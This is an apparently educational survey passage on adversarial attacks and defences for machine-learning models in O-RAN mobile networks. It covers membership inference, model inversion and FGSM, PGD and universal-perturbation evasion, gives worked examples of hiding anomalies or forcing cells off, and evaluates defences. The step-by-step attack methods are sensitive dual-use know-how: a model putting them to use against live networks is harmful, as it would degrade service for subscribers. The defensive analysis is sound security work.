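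Dayaratne and colleagues suggest that a hostile xApp could either search the shared database for remnants of the training data or alter the target's records and watch whether the steering decisions later change. The first method depends on a failure to delete data, and proper clean-up and read permissions would prevent it. The second requires write access, which only the monitoring xApp should have.

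Membership inference can look harmless on average and still expose some people. Suppose 10,000 of a million phones were in the training set. One attack flags 60 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others, which makes 6,000 correct flags and 396,000 false ones, so only 1.5 per cent of its flags are correct. A second attack flags 5 per cent of the phones in the training set and 0.01 per cent of the rest, which makes 500 correct flags and 99 false ones, so 83 per cent of its flags are correct. An operator testing for leaks should therefore check the most confident guesses as well as the overall accuracy.

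Model inversion can reveal a customer's location too. Suppose an attacker sees a prediction of 18 megabits per second for a phone and knows all its measurements except which of three cells it is using. The attacker queries the model with each cell in turn and gets 11, 18 and 25, so the phone is probably in the second cell. If several cells gave 18, the attacker could at best narrow the choice. Coarser outputs make such matches more likely, which gives the customer some protection.

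Another form of inversion searches for the input that a model most strongly associates with a category. For a category such as "congested", the search produces a typical congested cell, which reveals little about any one person. The result reveals much more when a category corresponds to a single subscriber or business site, which is a reason to avoid such categories when designing the model.

The strongest general protection against membership inference is differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. If one phone supplies 100 records, however, the limit for all of them together rises to e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. The operator therefore has to apply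 the guarantee to each phone's whole contribution. This requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, especially for rare situations.

Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, written with AT&T, lists controls that the O-RAN Alliance recommends, including differential privacy, splitting a model into parts and watermarking it. A watermark can help an owner prove that a copy is stolen, but it doesn't prevent the theft. Ericsson and AT&T expect strong access controls and monitoring to remain the best first line of defence while techniques specific to AI mature.

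### What stronger protection costs

Separate environments for training, testing and live operation limit how far an intruder can get with one account, but only if the credentials are separate too, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Separation requires more hardware and more copying of data, and each copy needs its own access rules. In the radio network, an operator can run several near-real-time controllers and keep less trusted xApps on a separate one. Those xApps then cannot easily share measurements with the others, so this suits an experimental application better than one that traffic steering depends on.

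Short-lived credentials make a stolen token less useful, because it expires after, say, five minutes instead of 30 days. Five minutes is still enough time to send 21 queries or download a small model. Short lifetimes also make the network more dependent on the service that issues the credentials. If 1,000 functions renew their tokens every five minutes, that service has to handle more than three requests a second, and an outage longer than five minutes could cut every function off from its data. A sensible compromise would be to use longer lifetimes for low-risk reading and shorter ones for replacing models.

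Restricting outputs protects both the model and its training data, but it can make the predictions less useful. The prediction xApp could return only the name of the best cell, without throughput figures. The steering xApp would then receive the same answer whether the best cell offered 40 megabits per second or 18.1 when the alternative offered 18, so it might move phones for almost no benefit. A compromise is to report throughput in three or four broad bands and give exact figures only to the applications that need them.

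Encryption protects parameters in storage and in transit. But a conventional server has to decrypt a model to use it, and an administrator or intruder with full control of the server can then copy the parameters from memory. A trusted execution environment guards against this by keeping the decrypted parameters in protected memory. The model's owner releases the decryption key only if a signed report from the processor shows that approved software is running in the environment. A supplier could use this to run a model on an operator's servers without revealing the parameters to the operator's staff.

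Protected memory requires suitable processors, adds processing time and makes faults harder to find, because engineers can't inspect it either. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing, memory access or power use. An operator would need to test whether an xApp still meets its deadline with the protection switched on, since a few decisions can be very late even when the average delay is small. The protected environment also still answers permitted queries, and 21 of them would still be enough to recover the linear model.

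Models on customers' phones are harder to keep secret, because an attacker can own the phone and examine it for as long as necessary. Not all phones have protected hardware, so an operator can't count on it. It is safer to assume that someone will extract the model's parameters, and to leave out of the phone's version anything that would harm customers or the network if it became public.

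## How altered measurements mislead a network model

To plan an evasion attack, an attacker mainly needs to know which way each measurement pushes the model's decision, and can learn this from a copy of the model.

### Finding the change that reverses a decision

Suppose an anomaly detector looks at three measurements of a cell: its traffic, the number of connected phones (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the number of active alarms. It calculates

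score = 0.8 × traffic − 0.5 × phones + 0.3 × alarms − 0.42

and reports an anomaly if the score is above zero. A cell with traffic of 0.9, phones of 0.4 and one alarm scores +0.4. The detector reports it, since heavy traffic from few phones is suspicious.

An attacker wants to hide the anomaly without changing any measurement by more than 0.3. The attacker uses the weights (0.8, −0.5 and 0.3) to choose whether to raise or lower each measurement. Lowering the traffic by 0.3 reduces the score by 0.24, raising the number of phones by 0.3 reduces it by 0.15, and lowering the alarms by 0.3 reduces it by 0.09. Together, these changes reduce the score by 0.48, to −0.08, so the detector now reports a normal cell.

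A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, uses the gradient instead:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, x' is the altered one and ε is the largest change allowed to any measurement. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each measurement increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every measurement by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. For the anomaly detector, the signs are −1, +1 and −1, which gives the same changes as before.

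Training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters and reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input so that the loss increases.

When a model takes more measurements, each change needed to mislead it can be much smaller. For a linear model, FGSM moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image with 128 by 128 points contains 49,152 numbers. If each weight has an absolute value of 0.001, using FGSM to change every number by 0.01 moves the score by about 0.49. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.002. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

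### Smaller steps, and one change for many inputs

FGSM calculates the gradient once and takes one large step, which can overshoot. Suppose a model's loss is highest when the attacker raises a certain measurement by 0.12, and falls beyond that. With ε at 0.3, FGSM raises the measurement by 0.3, which is more than the best value.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

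next x = clip(x + α·sign(∇L))

If a step takes any measurement more than ε from its original value, clipping moves it back to that limit. With steps of 0.05, PGD would reach 0.10, then 0.15, and then turn back because the gradient changes sign. PGD usually finds a more damaging input than FGSM but takes longer, since 20 steps require 20 gradients.

Both methods calculate a new change for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change, u, that an attacker can add to many different inputs. The attacker sets a limit on its size and a target, such as misleading the model on 90 per cent of a sample of inputs. The calculation works as follows:

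1. Start with u at zero.
2. Add u to the first input in the sample. If the model's decision changes, go on to the next input.
3. If the decision doesn't change, find the smallest extra change that would reverse it and add that to u.
4. If u now exceeds the size limit, reduce it to fit.
5. Continue through the sample, repeating if necessary, until u misleads the model often enough.

The change (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3) lowers every score in the anomaly detector by 0.48, so it is already universal in one direction and hides any anomaly that scores below 0.48. Making a normal cell look abnormal would take the opposite change. In a neural network, the decision boundary is curved, so one change can sometimes cause both kinds of error.

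An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong output, such as switching off a cell. In this targeted attack, the attacker uses step 3 to look for a change that produces that output.

### An early attack on an xApp's stored input

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the FGSM and PGD attacks on an xApp that classifies radio interference. The xApp reads a scalogram, a picture of how a signal's frequencies change over time. If it finds a chirp, interference that sweeps across frequencies, the base station switches to a slower but more robust way of encoding data. If it finds interference on one steady frequency, the base station moves to another channel. If it finds no interference, the base station does nothing.

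A malicious xApp replaced the stored scalograms with altered ones, which is possible where the shared database lets one xApp overwrite another's data. Before the attack, the classifier was 99.9 per cent accurate on simulated 5G signals. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero by changing each point in the scalogram by at most 4 per cent (ε = 0.04). FGSM, with larger changes, only reduced it to about 33 per cent, the same as random guessing among three categories.

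The xApp often reported a chirp when there was none, so the base station changed its encoding unnecessarily and more bits were lost. Average network capacity also fell. PGD did more damage than FGSM.

This was an early result under favourable conditions. The attacker knew all the model's parameters, a simple web server stood in for the controller's database, and MATLAB software simulated the base station. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier was fragile, but weaker evidence that a hostile supplier could exploit it in a working network.

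### Attacking without the parameters

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) no longer gave the attacker the model's parameters. They also built a working LTE and 5G network with a core, a base station, a phone, a jammer and an open-source near-real-time controller. The phone's traffic and the jamming signal travelled over the air, but the attacker still altered data stored in the controller.

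The first target was an xApp that checks spectrograms, which are pictures of radio signals, for interference. A malicious xApp recorded 3,000 spectrograms and the target's decision on each, then trained a substitute model on these pairs. It used the substitute to calculate a universal perturbation, which it added to new spectrograms before the target read them.

The researchers tried five designs for the substitute. Half the spectrograms contained interference, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The table compares FGSM at an ε of 0.2 with the universal perturbation at 0.5 because, at those settings, the two change the input by roughly similar amounts on average.

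| Substitute | Agreement with the target | Target's accuracy after FGSM | Target's accuracy after universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |

A universal perturbation built on DenseNet121, a large image-recognition network, worked almost as well as one built on a substitute with the target's own design, so the attacker didn't need to know that design. But a substitute that copies the target's decisions well isn't always a good basis for an attack. ResNet50 agreed with the target on 98.8 per cent of inputs, yet its universal perturbation did less damage than the one from the crude single-layer model. Models that make the same decisions on ordinary inputs can still respond differently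 to unusual ones.

The attack needed an ε only 0.09 higher than a white-box attack for a similar effect. The changes were not small, though. Judging from the study's figures, the picture values seem to run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.5 would allow a change of half the full range. At an ε of 0.1, the DenseNet121 perturbation left the target 98.8 per cent accurate. Nobody looks at these spectrograms during normal operation, so the changes don't have to fool a person, but an automatic check might detect them.

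Gajjar and colleagues repeated the attack on a version of the xApp that takes four measurements as input instead of a picture: signal quality, throughput, error rate and the encoding in use. The substitute's output matched this target's output 97.7 per cent of the time, and the universal perturbation again succeeded with smaller average changes than FGSM.

### The attacker's deadline

A near-real-time xApp may act within a second, so the attacker has to alter each record quickly. Calculating one FGSM change took 1.4 seconds with MobileNetV2, so 64.5 per cent of the spectrograms reached the target unaltered. With DenseNet121 it took 4 seconds, and 87.5 per cent arrived unaltered. These figures imply that a new spectrogram arrived about every half second. PGD and two other methods, which calculate several gradients for each input, were slower still.

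A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker calculates it in advance and only has to add it to each new input. At two spectrograms a second, collecting 3,000 examples for the substitute model would take about 25 minutes. The attacker can then train the substitute and prepare the perturbation with no deadline.

The timings depend on the equipment. The controller ran on a server with a 24-core processor, and a graphics processor could probably calculate an FGSM change much faster. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the one-second limit to stop attacks that calculate a separate change for each input.

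### Effects on the network

The researchers then measured a phone's uplink while the jammer was active. Without the attack, the xApp detected the interference and set the base station to adapt its encoding to the conditions. With the universal perturbation, the xApp often missed the interference, so the base station kept a fixed encoding, errors rose, and throughput fell. FGSM had a less consistent effect because the xApp read some spectrograms before the attacker had altered them.

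The researchers used MobileNetV2 for this test, although DenseNet121 had produced the strongest universal perturbation. In the earlier comparison, MobileNetV2's perturbation left the target 59.8 per cent accurate at the highest ε, above the researchers' 50 per cent threshold for a successful attack. The attack still harmed the network, so customers can notice a problem before a model becomes worse than guessing.

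The second target was an rApp that saves power by switching off cells during quiet periods. Each site had one coverage cell, which serves a wide area, and two capacity cells, which carry extra traffic nearby. The rApp read how busy these cells and their neighbours were and chose one of six actions: switching on or off the first capacity cell, the second, or both.

The researchers trained and tested the model on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network. With MobileNetV2 as the substitute and an ε of 0.5, a targeted universal perturbation produced the attacker's chosen action in 68.8 per cent of attempts and some wrong action in 90 per cent. With an ε of 0.1, those figures were 14.6 and 25.2 per cent. A larger ε didn't always help the attacker. With DenseNet121, the targeted success rate fell from 1.7 per cent at 0.1 to zero at 0.2, probably because values outside the valid range had to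 be cut back.

Time matters less for an rApp, but the number of cells can still limit an attacker. PGD took almost 30 minutes to alter 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. If the rApp used new data every 15 minutes, an attacker working at that speed could alter about 250 inputs per cycle. That is enough for a small area but not for a city with thousands of cells, unless the attacker uses a universal perturbation, which doesn't have this limit.

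The researchers ran the attack on an emulated network with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. They made the rApp switch off two capacity cells at peak time. The phones moved to the coverage cell, which became overloaded, and throughput dropped suddenly. Real operators may have a rule against switching off cells at busy times, which would prevent this outcome regardless of the model's output. The attack also overcame two common defences in the researchers' tests.

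### Smooth changes to measurements over time

Many network models use a series of measurements, such as a cell's load over the last 12 intervals, to detect a trend. An attacker who changes a single value in a series leaves a spike. According to *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025), changing one point in a series is like changing a whole line in an image. Small changes spread over many points can also be easy to notice, because attack methods like FGSM and PGD tend to push neighbouring values in opposite directions and produce a sawtooth pattern.

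Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, designed a method that avoids this pattern. It looks for the perturbation r that makes the following sum as small as possible:

−μD + α‖r‖ + λ(|r₁ − r₂| + |r₂ − r₃| + …)

D measures how much the model's output changes, and ‖r‖ is the size of the perturbation. The last term adds up the differences between neighbouring changes. The weights μ, α and λ set how much each term counts.

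For example, the perturbations (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same overall size. The jumps between neighbouring values add up to 0.6 in the first and zero in the second, so a high λ favours the second.

Pialla and colleagues tested the method on 128 general time-series datasets. It misled the model about as often as a standard method similar to PGD and usually made smaller changes. A small neural network trained to recognise altered series was right 62 per cent of the time for the standard method and 54.5 per cent for the smooth one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The same method without the smoothness term succeeded more often on almost every dataset, so an attacker has to choose between a higher success rate and changes that are harder to detect.

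Whether an alteration must be smooth to escape notice in an operations centre depends on the measurement. A power unit's temperature normally changes slowly, so a sawtooth pattern would stand out. Signal strength at a moving phone fluctuates widely, so a jagged change might pass as ordinary variation.

ETSI applies these findings to three telecom tasks. In anomaly detection, a smooth change that hides abnormal behaviour also misleads the systems that act on the detector's output. In predictive maintenance, an attacker can hide the warming of a failing unit. If the unit warms by half a degree a day, the attacker subtracts half a degree from the reading on the first day, one degree on the second and so on. The model then receives a constant temperature and predicts no failure. Adding a similar trend to the readings of a healthy unit would send a technician to the wrong site.

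ETSI warns that an attacker could trigger handovers to unsuitable cells and worsen service in a chosen area. For instance, the attacker could gradually lower the reported signal from the best cell, so that the phone appears to be moving away from it. ETSI did not test any of these attacks. It cites Pialla and colleagues for the first two tasks and extends the argument to the third, but their experiments used no network data and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The attacks are plausible, but their success rate in a real network is unknown.

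Overlapping data makes these attacks harder. A model that reads 12 values and runs after every new one uses each value in 12 successive decisions. If the attacker calculates the best change for each decision separately, the same reading may need 12 different false values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires one change per reading, shared by every decision that uses it. An attacker could instead rewrite the stored history before each decision, but anyone who kept an earlier copy would see the difference. *GENADA* (2026), another paper on time-series attacks, describes finding consistent changes that also work on other models as an active research problem.

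### Would a real attacker have this access?

Both O-RAN experiments assume that a hostile application can write to the data another application reads. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) object to such assumptions in *Wild Networks*, arguing that white-box and black-box attacks on a 5G network usually require the attacker to break into a well-protected system first, which is difficult and costly, and that real attackers may choose another method.

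An attacker with that much access might also not need FGSM. In the experiment by Sapavath and colleagues, the xApp wrote its classification back to the same server that held its input. A malicious xApp with permission to change both could have replaced "chirp" with "no interference". Altering the input makes more sense when the attacker can write measurements but not decisions. An altered input is also harder to investigate afterwards, because rerunning the model on the stored input gives the same wrong answer.

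Gajjar and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to compromised suppliers, excessive permissions and the lack of monitoring after an operator installs an application. They cite several breaches at telecom companies, including one at Japan's NTT Com that exposed information about nearly 18,000 organisations. These incidents make unauthorised reading of network data quite believable. However, they involved exposed or stolen data rather than altered measurements, so they are weaker evidence for this attack, which also requires writing data.

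The objection applies much less to someone who attacks from a phone. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a "myopic" attacker, who controls only their own devices, knows a few of the measurements the model probably uses, and never sees its output. This attacker cannot calculate the best change to those measurements and has to guess. But they need no access beyond an ordinary subscription, and they can add more phones cheaply.

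In one test, a model predicted the channel quality indicator, a number that phones report so the base station can choose how to send data. The model used the last 30 reports, one per second, and kept learning from new ones. The attacker's phone reported zero, the lowest possible value, once a minute for ten minutes. Only ten of the 600 reports were false, but each stayed in the model's input for 30 predictions, so they directly affected about half of all predictions. False reports that differed from the true value by at most three did much less damage.

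Another model divided transmission power among 20 phones according to their locations. When one phone reported that it was further from its base station than it really was, its spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum, rose by about 3 per cent. Other phones in the cell lost between 3 and 20 per cent.

Guessing often failed, however. In a model that sorted traffic by importance, the changes strongly affected three of the attacker's six devices and barely affected the other three. In a different model of channel quality, false signal-strength reports greatly reduced accuracy, but increasing only the number of packets or only the number of bytes had no effect.

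Apruzzese and colleagues had no access to an operator's AI equipment, so they rebuilt published models and altered public datasets to imitate what the phones would send. Their attacker is more realistic than the one in the O-RAN experiments, but their networks are less realistic. Not every successful attack from a phone counts as evasion. If the attacker's phones generate more traffic, the cell is in fact busier, and a model that reports congestion is correct.

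### What each kind of attacker has to get right

Practical constraints can make an attack on the anomaly detector fail. The attack lowered the number of alarms by 0.3, but a real database would store only whole alarms. Without that fractional change, the score falls by 0.39 instead of 0.48, to +0.01, and the detector still reports the anomaly. Removing the whole alarm would hide the anomaly, but it would exceed the attacker's limit and be easier to notice.

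Traffic and the number of phones also tend to rise and fall together. If the attacker has to lower both by 0.3 to keep them consistent, lowering the number of phones adds 0.15 to the score. Even with the fractional alarm, the total reduction is only 0.18, which leaves the score at +0.22. FGSM does not account for these constraints unless the attacker builds them into the calculation.

| Attacker's method | Valid values | Correlated measurements | Deadline |
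|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a database | Each value must fit the range and format of its field | The attacker must alter related records too, and may lack permission for some | After the real value arrives and before the model reads it, often within a second |
| Controlling a phone | The phone must send reports that the base station accepts | The base station's own measurements may contradict the report | The phone's normal reporting time, with the false value prepared in advance |
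| Transmitting interference | The receiver produces valid values itself | Many related measurements change together because the signal really changed | While the receiver is measuring the signal |

An attacker who can write to a database has the most precise control, since they can choose individual numbers. Such changes also leave the operator the clearest evidence if the base station or another system kept the original values. A phone's owner can falsify only what the phone reports or sends, and can't change the data after it reaches the network.

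An attacker using a transmitter has the least control over the final measurements. The transmitted signal weakens and changes on its way to the receiver, where it mixes with the genuine one. To make the receiver measure a particular pattern, the attacker has to estimate those effects and transmit at the right moment. Apruzzese and colleagues compare earlier attacks on models that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. One attack that assumed complete knowledge and free control of the input was highly effective. Another had to coincide with the victim's transmission, and without knowledge of the model it was much less successful.

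Attackers can also combine methods. Gajjar and colleagues describe research in which an outside organisation with legitimate access to a controller's analytics passed live data to a jammer. The jammer could use the data to transmit only when jamming was worthwhile, and it achieved an effect similar to constant jamming with much less energy. The attack didn't need to mislead a model, and it required only read access to the analytics, which an operator may grant far more readily than write access.

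## Defences against altered measurements and how well they hold

An operator can protect a model against altered measurements by training it differently, by checking or cleaning its input, or by combining several answers to the same question. Published results for these defences depend heavily on how hard the researchers tried to break them.

### Training on the attacker's inputs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for the altered inputs. Aleksander Madry and colleagues described this in 2017 as a problem with an inner and an outer part:

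min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value in δ larger than ε

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and L is the loss of a model with parameters θ. The inner part finds the most harmful change to each input, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss it causes. Training works as follows:

1. Take a small group of training examples.
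2. For each one, run an attack such as PGD on the current model to find a harmful δ within the limit.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the model comes closer to the right answer for x + δ.
4. Take the next group and calculate new changes, because the model is now different.

The three-measurement anomaly detector gave a suspicious cell a score of +0.4, and changes of up to 0.3 lowered this to −0.08. Ordinary training would count that example as correct, but adversarial training would count it as an error and try to find weights that keep even the worst-case score above zero. Those weights may fit unaltered data less well, so the model can lose some accuracy when nobody is attacking it.

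With five-step PGD, each training update takes about six gradient calculations instead of one. The finished model runs as fast as one trained without PGD, but it may resist only the kinds of attack used in training.

### Distillation and an early O-RAN test

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, trains two models of the same design. The "teacher" learns from the correct labels, and the "student" learns largely from the teacher's probabilities. A formula called softmax turns the teacher's score z for each answer into a probability:

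pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If the teacher scores "interference" at 4 and "no interference" at 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98.2 and 1.8 per cent, while a temperature of 10 gives 59.9 and 40.1 per cent. These softer probabilities contain more information about how the answers compare and are meant to make the student less sensitive to small changes in its input.

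In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested distillation on an xApp that detects a jammer. They used a working LTE and 5G network, whereas Sapavath and colleagues had simulated the base station. One version of the xApp read spectrograms, and the other read signal quality, throughput, error rate and encoding over 15 successive periods (60 values). A malicious xApp that knew the model's parameters used FGSM or PGD to alter these inputs in the controller's database.

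When the attacker could change each value by up to 0.1, accuracy fell from 98 per cent to zero for the spectrogram version and from 97.9 to 3.7 per cent for the measurement version. With distillation, accuracy under attack was 96 per cent for the spectrogram version and 98.3 per cent for the measurement version. The attacks also reduced the phone's throughput, and the distilled models restored it to about its level without an attack. The researchers present throughput only in graphs.

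The full control loop, from collecting data to sending an instruction, took 545.7 milliseconds with spectrograms and 55.84 milliseconds with measurements. Running the model took 44.03 and 2.35 milliseconds of that, respectively. Chiejina and colleagues did not time the defence separately, but the student model has the same design as the teacher, so distillation should add no delay.

In the same study, adversarial training helped much less than distillation. But the comparison favoured distillation, because the changes in the adversarial training examples were limited to 0.02, a fifth of the limit for the strongest attack. The jammer was also very powerful, which made its interference easier to detect than a weaker jammer's would be.

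More seriously, the researchers do not state whether they recalculated the attacks for the distilled model. If they reused changes designed for the original model, the high scores may only mean that the two models have different weaknesses. They also left for future work the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had already defeated defensive distillation on images in 2017.

### A later attack on the same xApp

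Gajjar and colleagues tested both defences on the same xApp design with their black-box attack, which trains a substitute model on the target's decisions. They measured how much each defence raised the average input change the attack needed to succeed. Distillation raised it by only 0.05. Adversarial training raised it by 0.16, and the attack succeeded at an average change of about 0.35.

The researchers believe distillation failed because the substitute model closely copied the protected model's decisions. Distillation weakens the protected model's gradients, but an attacker can use the substitute's gradients instead.

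Adversarial training probably did better than in 2024 because the researchers used a wider range of attacks. They added 10,500 altered spectrograms to 1,500 originals, using seven limits on the size of the alterations, from 0.02 to 0.5. For the power-saving rApp, adversarial training also worked better overall than distillation, although distillation was more effective against small changes.

The later study weakens the case for distillation, but it does not contradict the 2024 figures because its attacker could make much larger changes. Adversarial training looks more useful. If the spectrogram's values run from 0 to 1, a simple input check would have a good chance of detecting an average change of 0.35. However, the researchers created the training examples with the same substitute that the attacker used, and a real operator would have to guess which one to use. Both studies also seem to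 have used altered examples prepared in advance, so they did not test full adversarial training, which recalculates the changes as the model learns.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Without such an attacker, a defence can pass a test merely because it disrupts one method of attack.

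Suppose a model's score for "interference" is 20 points higher than its score for "no interference". At a temperature of 1, the probability of interference is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient may then both be zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the input unchanged. The protection would appear perfect in the test, even if a modest change to the input could reverse the decision. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper that such hidden gradients give "a false sense of security".

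An adaptive evaluation might proceed like this:

1. Give the attacker the model, the defence and any detection thresholds.
2. Attack the whole system. If another program cleans the input first, include it in the gradient calculation. If a detector checks the input, penalise changes that would set it off.
3. If the gradients vanish, use the scores before softmax, a substitute model or a search that needs only the outputs.
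4. Increase the permitted change until the defence fails. If the attack still fails with no limit at all, the attack itself is probably faulty.
5. Report the worst result from all the attacks.

Chiejina and colleagues do not report an evaluation of this kind. Gajjar and colleagues came closer, since their attacker appears to have copied the defended model, but the attacker did not use any knowledge of the defence. Their results therefore show that both defences can fail, and a better-informed attacker might need smaller changes to defeat them.

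### Rebuilding the input with an autoencoder

An autoencoder can clean measurements before they reach a model. One part compresses the input, for example from 60 numbers to 10, and another rebuilds the 60 from those 10. The model then receives the rebuilt values instead of the originals. Because 10 numbers cannot hold every detail, an autoencoder trained on clean telemetry keeps common patterns and tends to lose unusual ones, including many of an attacker's changes.

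Groen and colleagues placed an autoencoder in front of an xApp that chooses a scheduling policy and divides 50 blocks of radio capacity among three types of service. Their attacker added random noise to the measurements. Without the autoencoder, the noise changed more than 95 per cent of the xApp's actions. With it, the noise still changed the scheduling policy about 70 per cent of the time and the division of capacity about 30 per cent of the time.

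The errors also became smaller. The average distance between the intended and actual division of capacity fell by a factor of more than 13. The distance for scheduling fell by about half, but this figure means little because the researchers numbered the policies 0, 1 and 2, and choosing policy 2 instead of policy 0 is not necessarily twice as bad as choosing policy 1.

Random noise is also a weak attack, and the researchers give no figure for the autoencoder's delay. An adaptive attacker would look for a harmful change that the autoencoder rebuilds faithfully, by maximising

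model's loss − λ × (difference between the input and its rebuilt version)

A larger λ makes the attacker favour changes that look normal. Uddin and colleagues did not include such an attacker either when they tested an autoencoder with backdoor triggers.

### Comparing measurements from separate sources

A cross-check uses measurements that an attacker would find hard to change together. The operator uses clean data to fit a model that predicts one measurement from others that come from a different source. During operation, software compares the reported value with the prediction. If the two differ too much, the software rejects the reported value and uses an earlier value or a fixed rule.

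Suppose a base station predicts from its own counters that a phone's signal quality is 18 decibels, with a typical error of 2. The phone reports 6, which is six typical errors away, so a check that allows at most four rejects it. An attacker who knows the limit can still report 10.1. The check has reduced how far the attacker can shift the value from 12 decibels to just under 8, and whether that is enough depends on how the model uses the value.

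The sources must really be separate. If the phone's report and the base station's counters are in the same database, a hostile xApp with write access can change both, although signed records would expose the change.

*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) combines several checks for the near-real-time controller. One examines the structure and meaning of E2 messages. Another uses a sequence neural network to score how unusual new telemetry is, given recent telemetry. A third requests a hash from each running xApp to check whether its code has changed. An xApp that was already hostile when the operator approved it would pass the hash check, and an attacker could try to evade the neural network, as with any other model.

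In their 2024 work on traffic steering, Dayaratne and colleagues suggest training a model on how legitimate xApps normally use the database and contact base stations, so that unusual behaviour would raise an alert. They also recommend stricter access control and repeated identity checks. They report no experiment, so they give no figures for accuracy, throughput or delay. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues later used language models to detect anomalies when an attacker has manipulated the shared database.

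### Why several models may share a weakness

An ensemble runs several models on the same task and takes the majority answer. Suppose an attack misleads each of three models on 30 per cent of inputs. Voting helps if their errors are independent, because at least two models are then wrong on only 21.6 per cent of inputs. If all three fail on the same inputs, the ensemble is still wrong 30 per cent of the time.

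The models are unlikely to make independent errors when they learn from the same data. In experiments by Gajjar and colleagues, changes calculated on DenseNet121 misled a target model with a very different design. An adaptive attacker can also add up the losses of all the models and search for a single change that increases the total.

Models that read different inputs offer more protection. One model could detect jamming from spectrograms and another from error rates, so the attacker would have to alter both. If the models disagreed, the base station could adapt its encoding, which may reduce speed if there is no jammer. Neither Chiejina and colleagues nor Gajjar and colleagues tested an ensemble, so its value for an xApp is still uncertain.

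### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote, but it uses one model and many noisy copies of the input:

1. Make N copies of the input and add random noise to every value, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the votes to calculate a distance, called the certified radius, within which no change to the input can alter the answer.

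*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the usual formula for the radius:

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the model gives its most common answer under noise, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

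Suppose a model has two possible answers, σ is 0.25, and the model gives the same answer for all 200 noisy copies. With 99.9 per cent confidence, p₁ is at least 0.966 and p₂ is at most 0.034, so the radius is about 0.46. If there were only 20 copies, all with the same answer, the radius would be 0.14, because fewer votes leave more doubt about the true probabilities. With 10,000, it would be 0.80.

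The guarantee holds for every change shorter than r, whatever the attacker knows and however they calculated the change, including by methods researchers haven't thought of. However, it covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too. The 99.9 per cent confidence applies to each certificate separately, so a system that issues one every second could issue up to about 86 invalid ones a day on average.

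More noise can increase the radius but makes the inputs harder to classify. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) describes this trade-off for gas sensors, and it applies equally to network measurements.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested smoothing with 20 noisy copies of the input for each prediction and 200 for each certificate, using attacks generated on a substitute model. In every test, the detector resisted the attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the attack tests counted only inputs that the detector had classified correctly before the attack. The paper attributes the gap to cautious certificates, but attacks designed for the smoothed detector itself might have narrowed it.

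The running time of randomized smoothing is a problem for xApps. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. In Chiejina and colleagues' system, running the spectrogram model 20 times in sequence would take 881 milliseconds and lengthen the whole loop to about 1.4 seconds. With the measurement model, the loop would take only about 100 milliseconds for 20 runs and about 520 milliseconds for 200. A graphics processor could run many copies at once, which might make spectrograms practical too.

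### Mathematical distance and real attacks

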